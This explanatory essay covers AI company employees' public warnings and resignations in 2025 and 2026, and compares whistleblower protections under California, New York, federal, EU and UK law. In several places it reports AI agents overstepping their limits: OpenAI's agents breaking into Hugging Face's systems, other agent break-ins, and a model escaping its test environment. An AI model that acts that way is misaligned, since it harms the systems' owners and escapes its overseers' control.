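AI company staff continued to resign publicly. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, warned that AI companies were taking a risky gamble with humanity (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he didn't specify why he was leaving. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave outsiders nothing they could investigate.

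Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, and that she expected commercial pressure to erode the promise. Her concern was much narrower than Sharma's and easier to check, because anyone can compare the chatbot's answers about a product before and after the product's maker starts advertising.

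### Pacing the Frontier

The largest warning came on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies wrote that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. These might include ways for one country to verify that another had slowed down.

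*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved that day, with 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names. About 24% were anonymous, compared with 46% in 2024. Of the signatories, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nanda signed again, as did Daniel Ziegler, who had signed in 2024 as a former OpenAI employee and now worked at Anthropic. Bilal Chughtai, then a safety engineer at Google, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, also signed.

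The signatories are a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures from each company by the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The figures are rough because some of the Google signatories may work outside DeepMind and many employees had had little time to see the letter. Staff who didn't sign may agree or disagree with it. The signatories also include recruiters and salespeople, whose opinions about automated research carry less weight than a chief scientist's.

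The letter contained hardly any new facts. Its main factual claim was that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and Anthropic had already disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. But people learned from the letter how many insiders, some very senior, would put their names to the concern. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, wrote that the letter helped establish "common knowledge". Such knowledge can embolden people who have kept quiet because each expected to be ignored.

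Some press coverage overstated what the signatories had asked for. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but they had asked only for the means to slow down later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. A few individuals did go further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

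Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft. He said experts disagreed about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures, especially from senior people. This is probably true, but it means the number of signatures measures support for a cautious request, not for the fears many signatories expressed elsewhere.

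CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately answer CNN. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The staff's employers wanted them to speak, so they were not using an independent right to warn. This may explain why the letter didn't criticise any company's conduct, even though OpenAI's agents had just broken into another firm.

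### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon did criticise the companies when he resigned on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* gives the text of his posts. The closest he came to disclosing a new fact was his claim that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

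Outsiders couldn't check what people had told Coxon privately, but his colleagues could say whether it matched their own experience. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks also said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

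Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's alignment work for weaknesses, put the chance of extinction above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The second statement is more useful because his job puts him in a good position to know about it. He added that he considered the risk from present models low.

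*Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site 444, gives the 10% figure as Anthropic's own estimate, though Hubinger had written that it was what he "personally" thought. Employees can hardly prevent their personal opinions from being attributed to their company, but such misattribution gives companies a reason to worry about what their staff say.

Coxon also wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He expected that the pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. This honest qualification makes his criticism a prediction rather than an accusation of misconduct. He could still argue that joining such a race is irresponsible even for a careful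 company, but that is a moral judgement on which his inside knowledge gives him little extra authority.

Hubinger and Marks don't appear to have suffered for agreeing with him. Within days, three OpenAI researchers made similar statements on X. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni also put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%, and Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

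### Robinson on OpenAI's culture

David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* on 3 October why he had quit OpenAI after three and a half years. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft the company's rules on when a model is too dangerous to release. He therefore knew first-hand how the company prepared its public reassurances.

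He objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. His reasoning is sound but limited. A company that learns mainly from failures has to have some, and that is tolerable only while each one is small enough to recover from. David Parnas said much the same about missile-defence software, which nobody could debug by using it in a nuclear war.

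444 reports Robinson's most useful factual claim, that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without enough time to assess the risks. Someone with access to the company's records could check this by comparing when safety staff received each model, when they finished testing it, and when the company released it. His opinion that the culture is "broken" is harder to test. His proposal to run AI companies more like nuclear power plants or busy airports is also harder to test, because people in those industries know much better what can go wrong.

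OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. There was some evidence for this, since five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in internal alignment tests. But holding back one model doesn't show that staff had enough time to examine the other twelve.

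Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, and said he alone decided to speak. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian report, adds that people accused of resigning as part of a coordinated campaign have denied doing so. Hiring publicists is evidence that Robinson wanted attention, as anyone who warns the public does, but it has no bearing on how long OpenAI spends testing its models.

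### Dismissals at OpenAI

Two disputes about dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 are harder to judge than the resignations. In January the company dismissed the executive who led its product policy team. In February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, and that she had opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. She called the accusation absolutely false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any concern she had raised. She had made her objections inside the company, so they were not a public warning. Outsiders haven't seen the evidence, so they have no good basis for taking either side.

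On 1 October, OpenAI said it had parted with three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Balesni, Korbak and Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* says the company accused them of passing material to an unnamed outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their Hugging Face investigation.

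In a published letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three said that Balesni's work involved other companies and that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

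OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that the investigation had found a breach going beyond what the researchers described, but did not say what that breach was. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would stay "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, which implies that it didn't regard the researchers' actions as good-faith mistakes.

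In OpenAI's favour, Korbak had criticised the company publicly without immediately losing his job, and a company that lets evaluators into its offices needs rules about what they may take away. The researchers can point out that the only breach anyone has described publicly is talking to outside experts in the course of safety work. Neither side has proposed that an independent person read the messages and interview the investigators, although this might settle the matter quickly.

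Even if OpenAI is right, the three researchers make a fair point about the effect on other staff, who don't know what the breach was and so can't tell which messages to an evaluator would get them fired. The second principle of the 2024 letter asked companies to let staff take concerns to an independent expert organisation. METR is about the closest existing match, and OpenAI employees now have reason to hesitate before emailing it.

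### Are the warnings marketing?

By September 2026 AI companies had an obvious reason to advertise, which strengthened the suspicion that talk of catastrophe is publicity. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing to list too.

The objection applies better to some warnings than others. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff had to stay six months before any of their shares vested, and that he had left after four. He therefore had no shares in the company whose valuation he was supposedly raising. A company also has little to gain when a team leader says it has no plan for controlling what it hopes to build, or when the man responsible for its safety reports says it was in too much of a hurry. The July letter is more like an advertisement. Its signatories said their employers' technology might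 be about to transform the world and accused nobody, and two of the employers promoted the letter.

The fears are also older than the present boom. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. The survey came out before ChatGPT, and many respondents had no AI company to promote. Marketing departments are therefore unlikely to have invented the fears, though the survey doesn't show that the fears are justified.

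### Do they serve large companies?

A subtler objection is that warnings invite rules that could favor established companies. If every developer must pay for two years of testing before it releases a model, a company with billions in revenue can afford it, but a new rival may never start. A limit on the pace of progress could also preserve the lead of whichever developer is ahead when the limit takes effect.

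Anthropic's behaviour that summer gives the critics some support. It did not sign a July letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Willison, 2026). Three days after the letter, it published its own statement calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a rival's model. Such a crackdown might protect the public from dangerous copies, but it would certainly also shield Anthropic from cheaper competitors. The company said it had never advocated banning open-weight models.

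But self-interest is a stronger reason to doubt the proposed remedy than to doubt the warning. A pharmaceutical company may exaggerate the need for its own drug even when the disease is real. Rules on the most capable models would also bind the leading companies first, since they make those models. Employees of smaller developers, such as Schulman's company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter too.

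Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues, because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves. Companies that want a slowdown may therefore need to ask the US government to take part, even if none of them hopes to profit from it. Legislators can guard against self-interested appeals by asking who would bear the cost of each proposed rule, and by hearing from companies that oppose it.

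### Can anyone check the probabilities?

Critics of numerical estimates of extinction point out, as 444 reports, that nobody can currently confirm or refute them scientifically. The difficulty is worse than it sounds. Suppose we are equally inclined to trust one forecaster who says the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years is 1% and another who says it is 10%. Ten years pass and nothing happens. The first forecaster had given this outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so our confidence in the first should now be

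0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

A decade of waiting would raise our confidence only from 50% to 52%. Even if the second forecaster had said 50%, it would rise only to 66%. If the catastrophe happened, nobody would survive to revise their confidence.

The estimates also often measure different things. Hubinger's was for the next decade. In October, Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, estimated a chance of around 50% that building AI more intelligent than people would destroy humanity, but he set no deadline. It would therefore be a mistake to average the two numbers or to treat the gap between them as a measure of how much the men disagree.

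Still, reassurances have the same problem, since they rely on a near-zero probability that nobody can check either. A government deciding whether to restrict AI has to act on some view of the risk, and a stated number at least lets others see how worried a person is and ask why. But the number adds no evidence. "More than 10%" summarizes Hubinger's reasons, and readers who haven't seen those reasons should not treat it as a measurement.

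People who warn about AI could make their reliability easier to check by making dated predictions about the near future. For example, a researcher could give the probability that a model will escape from its test environment again within a year, or that AI will do most of a company's research by the end of 2027. People could score such forecasts soon enough to learn from them. A bad record would be a reason to trust the researcher less, although a good one wouldn't prove that she was right about extinction.

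### When company heads warn as well

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic appealed for a slower pace, company heads were warning the public about AI while President Trump was reassuring people. In an ordinary dispute, the company reassures the public and its employee contradicts it. The government also had an interest in keeping people calm. Axios estimated that about 40% of the stock market depended on optimism about AI.

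Trump's administration was stricter with AI companies than his remarks suggested. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. At the end of September, Trump met the companies' leaders, and six firms signed a voluntary pledge to regulate themselves. He called the pledge "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

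Company heads who think the pace is dangerous usually say they don't slow down because a company that did so alone would lose out to its rivals. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a benefit of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

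The comparison is partly fair. It assumes that a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage and does little to reduce the danger, since its rival carries on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can slow down alone for a while, by pausing some training after their agents broke into other companies' systems, but neither has shown that it would accept falling behind for long. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, about two weeks before Amodei's appeal.

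An employee who warns about AI in general may now just be agreeing with her chief executive. She risks little by doing so, which makes her warning weaker evidence of independent conviction. A chief executive's warning can even reassure the public, since a company that talks frankly about the danger seems like one they can trust to handle it. Coxon complained partly about this, writing that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to build the technology themselves. Staff still need to be independent of the company to say that it is less careful than its chief executive claims.

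### What the warnings changed

Hubinger, Marks and Wang were all responding to Coxon, so they probably would not have said what they did that week if he had not resigned. His posts probably also led reporters to ask the president about extinction.

It is much harder to credit the warnings with changing what companies do. Anthropic called for an international pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly two months before the letter and three before Coxon resigned. On the day the letter appeared, Altman said publicly that AI development might need pacing, but the attack on Hugging Face had already shaken him and led OpenAI to pause some training. OpenAI cited test results, not its critics' arguments, as its reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Private pressure from worried staff may have influenced any of these decisions, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

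The same caution applies to the voluntary pledge at the White House, which came only a few weeks after the warnings but also after several break-ins by AI agents and Amodei's appeal. The pledge also does not give the signatories of the July letter what they asked for, because a promise by American companies to regulate themselves creates no international means of slowing down.

The break-ins probably did more to change opinion than any employee's forecast. People could argue about whether 10% was too high, but nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. The public learned of that attack because the victim detected and reported it. When a danger has no outside victim, such as a failed test on an unreleased model, the first person able to report it will often be an employee whose contract forbids her to disclose that kind of fact.

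## What the law protects

American law mostly protects employees who tell the authorities about a danger, not those who tell the public. In 2007 Boeing fired two auditors, Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides, for talking to the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about problems with the company's internal controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids publicly traded companies from punishing staff who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The auditors argued that a newspaper article is a way to get information to Congress. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), because Congress had listed the people an employee could safely tell and reporters weren't on the list.

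The auditors couldn't rely on freedom of speech either, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, not private companies such as Boeing. In most states a private employer may dismiss people for almost any reason that no statute forbids. An employee therefore needs a statute that makes her statement a protected disclosure, for which retaliation is illegal.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
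|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected breaches of law | Government agencies, and people in the company who can act | Lost pay, damages and a penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the gravest risks | Catastrophic dangers, and breaches of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who can act | Court orders and legal fees, on top of other remedies |
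| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Present and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, "substantial and specific" dangers, and weak security against theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Present and former employees, and many contractors | Breaches of law, and "substantial and specific" dangers | Public bodies and supervisors | Reinstatement, lost pay and penalties |
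| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, on conditions, the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees and many other workers | Breaches of law, and dangers to health or safety | The employer, regulators and, on conditions, the public | Compensation with no upper limit, and occasionally reinstatement |

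### California's two statutes

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) called California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. The statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2026), protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of law, even if reporting it is part of her job. This matters for safety researchers because reporting problems is most of what they do, and a company might otherwise argue that their reports were unprotected because they were only doing their jobs.

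Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove it in the case of the executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 after she opposed a product launch. California law makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee must show that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If it dismisses her within 90 days of the disclosure, the court presumes retaliation until the company gives a legitimate reason.

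A company can owe a penalty of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to Shouse Law Group. That is about what the median engineer at Anthropic earns in a week, based on the self-reported figure of $557,000 a year cited in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). Damages for lost pay are a much bigger deterrent.

Section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who reports something dangerous but lawful. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) partly fills this gap. It protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only by employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. Jacob Coxon, who researched pretraining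 at Anthropic, might not have qualified.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 500 users, one at a time, no single incident would pass 50 deaths. To be protected, an employee who reported the danger would therefore have to find some law that the company had broken.

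A protected report may also never reach the public. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and from 2027 must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about them. The annual report might include how many employees reported dangers without describing any of those dangers.

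SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The largest developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, but these duties give staff more violations to report. If a company claims to have tested a model thoroughly for catastrophic risks and an engineer knows that it didn't, she can report this as a violation of law, and section 1102.5 protects her even if she has no responsibility for safety.

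### The federal bill and New York's laws

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would apply in every state. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the Secretary did not issue a final decision within 180 days.

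Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights or force an employee into private arbitration first. In Hohfeld's terms, that is an immunity, because the company would have no power to remove the protection with an exit agreement like OpenAI's. SB 53 similarly bars contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects.

The value of double back pay depends on whether "pay" includes shares. Ganz and Koch put equity at 44 to 57% of the pay of Anthropic's engineers. If someone who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in shares, wins her case after a year out of work and the court doubles only her salary, she gets about $557,000, which is what she would have earned had she kept quiet. If the court also doubles the shares, she gets $1.1 million. Ganz and Koch think she could probably recover lost equity under existing case law, but they want this written into the statute.

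Many AI staff in the United States depend on their employer for a visa. A dismissed worker on the usual skilled-worker visa has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country, while a retaliation case can take years. The bill has no provision for workers in this position.

A year after the bill was introduced, BillTrack50 still listed its referral to a Senate committee as the last action. In late September 2026 Grassley tried and failed to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it lapses, and its supporters will have to start again in a new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November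 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's existing protections. It would set federal safety rules for the most capable models. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so safety staff would have less protection if Congress replaced the whole statute and left out its employee protections. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has been reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws that are less strict.

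New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law and put the Department of Financial Services in charge of enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But none of the ten section titles in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mentions whistleblowers.

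Staff in New York would probably rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law instead. Since 2022 it has protected people who report an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, a term that does not cover newspapers.

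### Dangers that break no law

In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, AI company staff complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Law often lags behind new technology. Bullock and Arnold recall that after Napster started letting people swap music files in 1999, courts took years to decide which file-sharing services were legal.

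Bullock and Arnold also describe a hypothetical case in which a routine test shows that a new model can easily be induced to plan cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get round, releases the model and misdescribes the test results. Writing before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether this was unlawful, and doubted that an employee who told a government agency in confidence would have any legal recourse if the company fired her. Her position may be no better today. The damage is far below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion, so she would have to argue that the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

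The federal bill has no such threshold. It covers any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The law that protects federal civil servants uses the same phrase, and judges have interpreted it in a case about a police chief.

Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police when she told the *Washington Post* in December 2003 that a shortage of officers was making Washington's parks and parkways less safe. The government dismissed her the following year. In 2008 a federal appeals court said in her case that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The law does not protect a disclosure about harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions. The court later held that some of her statements did reveal a substantial and specific danger,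 and she got her job back in 2011.

An employee who reports that a released model will help anyone attack a hospital's computers would probably meet this standard. Someone who reports only that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade probably would not, because a judge could call that harm speculative and distant. Bullock and Arnold likewise expect that the bill would not protect fears of highly speculative future harms. How a judge would treat a 5% chance of an enormous disaster is less clear. The rule for deciding whether a warning is worth its downsides multiplies the probability by the damage, so a 5% chance can easily be enough. But a judge who requires the harm to be likely, however large it is, might find 5% too low.

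The standard therefore partly answers the 2024 letter. It suits an insider with a test result, whose information is the hardest for the public to get elsewhere, but does little for an insider worried about where the technology is heading.

### When European and British law protect going public

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety and data protection. Each country implements it through its own legislation. Whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extended the directive to breaches of that act. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, before this extension took effect.

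The directive protects someone who goes to the public if any of these conditions holds:

- She has reported the breach to the authorities, whether or not she told her employer first, and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
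- She reasonably believes that if she went to the authorities she would risk retaliation, or that they would be unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because they are colluding with the wrongdoer.

All three cases require a breach, or reasonable grounds to believe there is one. The directive defines a breach broadly enough to include conduct that follows the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose, but the definition does not cover a danger that no rule addresses.

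Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 has no such limit. A worker may disclose information that she reasonably believes to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law, as long as she also reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest. To keep this protection when she goes to a newspaper, she must meet further conditions:

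- She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true, and she isn't acting for personal gain.
- She has already told her employer or an official regulator much the same thing, or she reasonably expects to suffer for telling them. If no regulator covers the subject, a reasonable fear that her employer will destroy the evidence is also enough.
- Going to the newspaper is reasonable in all the circumstances, including how serious the danger is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer did or might have done about an earlier report.

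If the danger is exceptionally serious, she does not have to meet the second condition. Any term in her contract that would stop her from making a protected disclosure is void.

British judges also require a disclosure to contain information, not just an accusation. In Cavendish Munro v. Geduld, an appeal tribunal used a hospital as an example. A nurse who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks gives information, but one who says only that the hospital is breaking safety rules does not. Later judges have softened the distinction, because an accusation can contain enough facts to count as information. Coxon's remark that his employers were "gambling with our lives" would probably fail this test on its own. David Robinson's claim that OpenAI left too little time to assess risks before launches comes closer to passing.

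### A researcher goes to a newspaper

Suppose a company gives its safety team nine days to test whether a new model could help someone attack an electricity grid. A researcher on the team thinks the work needs six weeks. No law sets a minimum, and the company has never promised one. She complains to her manager, who does nothing. After the company releases the model, she tells a newspaper that it is dangerously undertested and that her team had nine days. The company fires her for giving the interview.

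**In San Francisco**, section 1102.5 doesn't protect her, because she hasn't reported a breach of law and a newspaper is not among the permitted recipients. SB 53 covers her because testing for such risks is her job, and the danger might qualify if an attack on the grid could kill more than 50 people, but SB 53 doesn't protect reports to a newspaper either. If she had told only the attorney general, the company could not lawfully have fired her for it. A judge could have ordered the company to keep her on while the case went ahead, and an appeal would not have suspended that order.

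In the United States, an employee who makes a protected report to the attorney general can still be fired for later warning the public in a newspaper interview. If she challenged the firing, the company would win if it could prove that it would have fired her for the interview even without the report.

She would also lose under the federal bill, if it passed, because it too protects only reports to listed recipients. She would lose in New York for the same reason, though the danger itself might qualify.

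**In Paris**, her protection depends largely on the AI Act, which requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and reduce the gravest risks. Nine days of testing might therefore be a breach. If she reasonably believed that it was, the directive would protect her for giving the interview if she had either reported the breach to the AI Office and waited three months without result, or had reason to fear imminent or irreversible damage. If she had no reason to believe there was a breach, the directive would not protect her even for telling the AI Office. She would be in a similar position if the company had not yet released the model, since the act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

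**In London** she has the best chance. She gave specific information about a danger, had already told her manager and took no money. A tribunal would ask whether going to the newspaper was reasonable. It might find that she should have tried a regulator first, though Britain has no single AI regulator and she could fairly say it wasn't clear which one to try. The company would also argue that nobody's safety was "likely" to be in danger if an attack was improbable. She could answer that releasing the model puts people at risk now, just as a missing guard rail does before anyone falls. The tribunal would not rule until long after she had lost her job.

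### A contractor and a government scientist

Suppose she did the same tests as a contractor. California's two statutes cover employees, though courts there treat many people companies call contractors as employees. The federal bill, New York's section 740 and the EU directive all include contractors. British law covers agency staff and some others who work on terms the company sets, but generally not a consultant who runs her own business. None of the American measures would protect her for giving the newspaper interview.

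The federal bill also would not protect outside evaluators from retaliation by an AI company that doesn't pay them, because it defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. METR took no money from OpenAI for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would not have been its investigators' employer under the bill and could have retaliated against them without breaching it. Evaluators would lose this protection by refusing payment, even though refusing it is what makes them independent. Ganz and Koch recommend that such laws cover outside organisations that assess AI risks, and the people who work for them.

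The First Amendment can protect a scientist who tests AI models for the US government, because the government is her employer. In Pickering v. Board of Education (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whose school board had dismissed him for a letter to a newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. Judges weigh a public employee's interest in speaking as a citizen about a matter of public concern against the government's interest in running public services efficiently.

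Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006) limits that protection. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo to his superiors arguing that a sheriff's deputy had misled a judge to get a search warrant. He said they then reassigned him and refused him a promotion. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he had written the memo as part of his official duties and not as a citizen, so the First Amendment did not protect it.

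The Constitution doesn't protect the government scientist if she writes to her director that a model is undertested, because she is then doing her job. It may protect her if she tells a newspaper the same thing on her own time and in her own name, unless speaking to the press is part of her job. Public employees thus have a reason to skip the channels that De George wanted people to try first. The Supreme Court left open whether its rule applies to academic work, and the federal appeals court that covers California has held that it doesn't, which matters to professors at state universities such as Berkeley.

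The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who make "any disclosure" that they reasonably believe shows a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. This protection covers disclosures to reporters. In 2003, just after a warning about hijackers, an air marshal named Robert MacLean told MSNBC that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money. The agency dropped the plan after members of Congress protested, but later fired MacLean for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two, because only the agency's own regulations had forbidden the disclosure, and the Act's exception required a statute.

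The scientist who tests AI models would still run some risks. The board that hears these cases has held that a disclosure of an outside body's wrongdoing is protected only if the wrongdoing affects the government's own interests or reputation. She would have a better argument if officials had told the public that they had checked the model and found it safe. If she gave technical details, she might also break a statute that makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' trade secrets.

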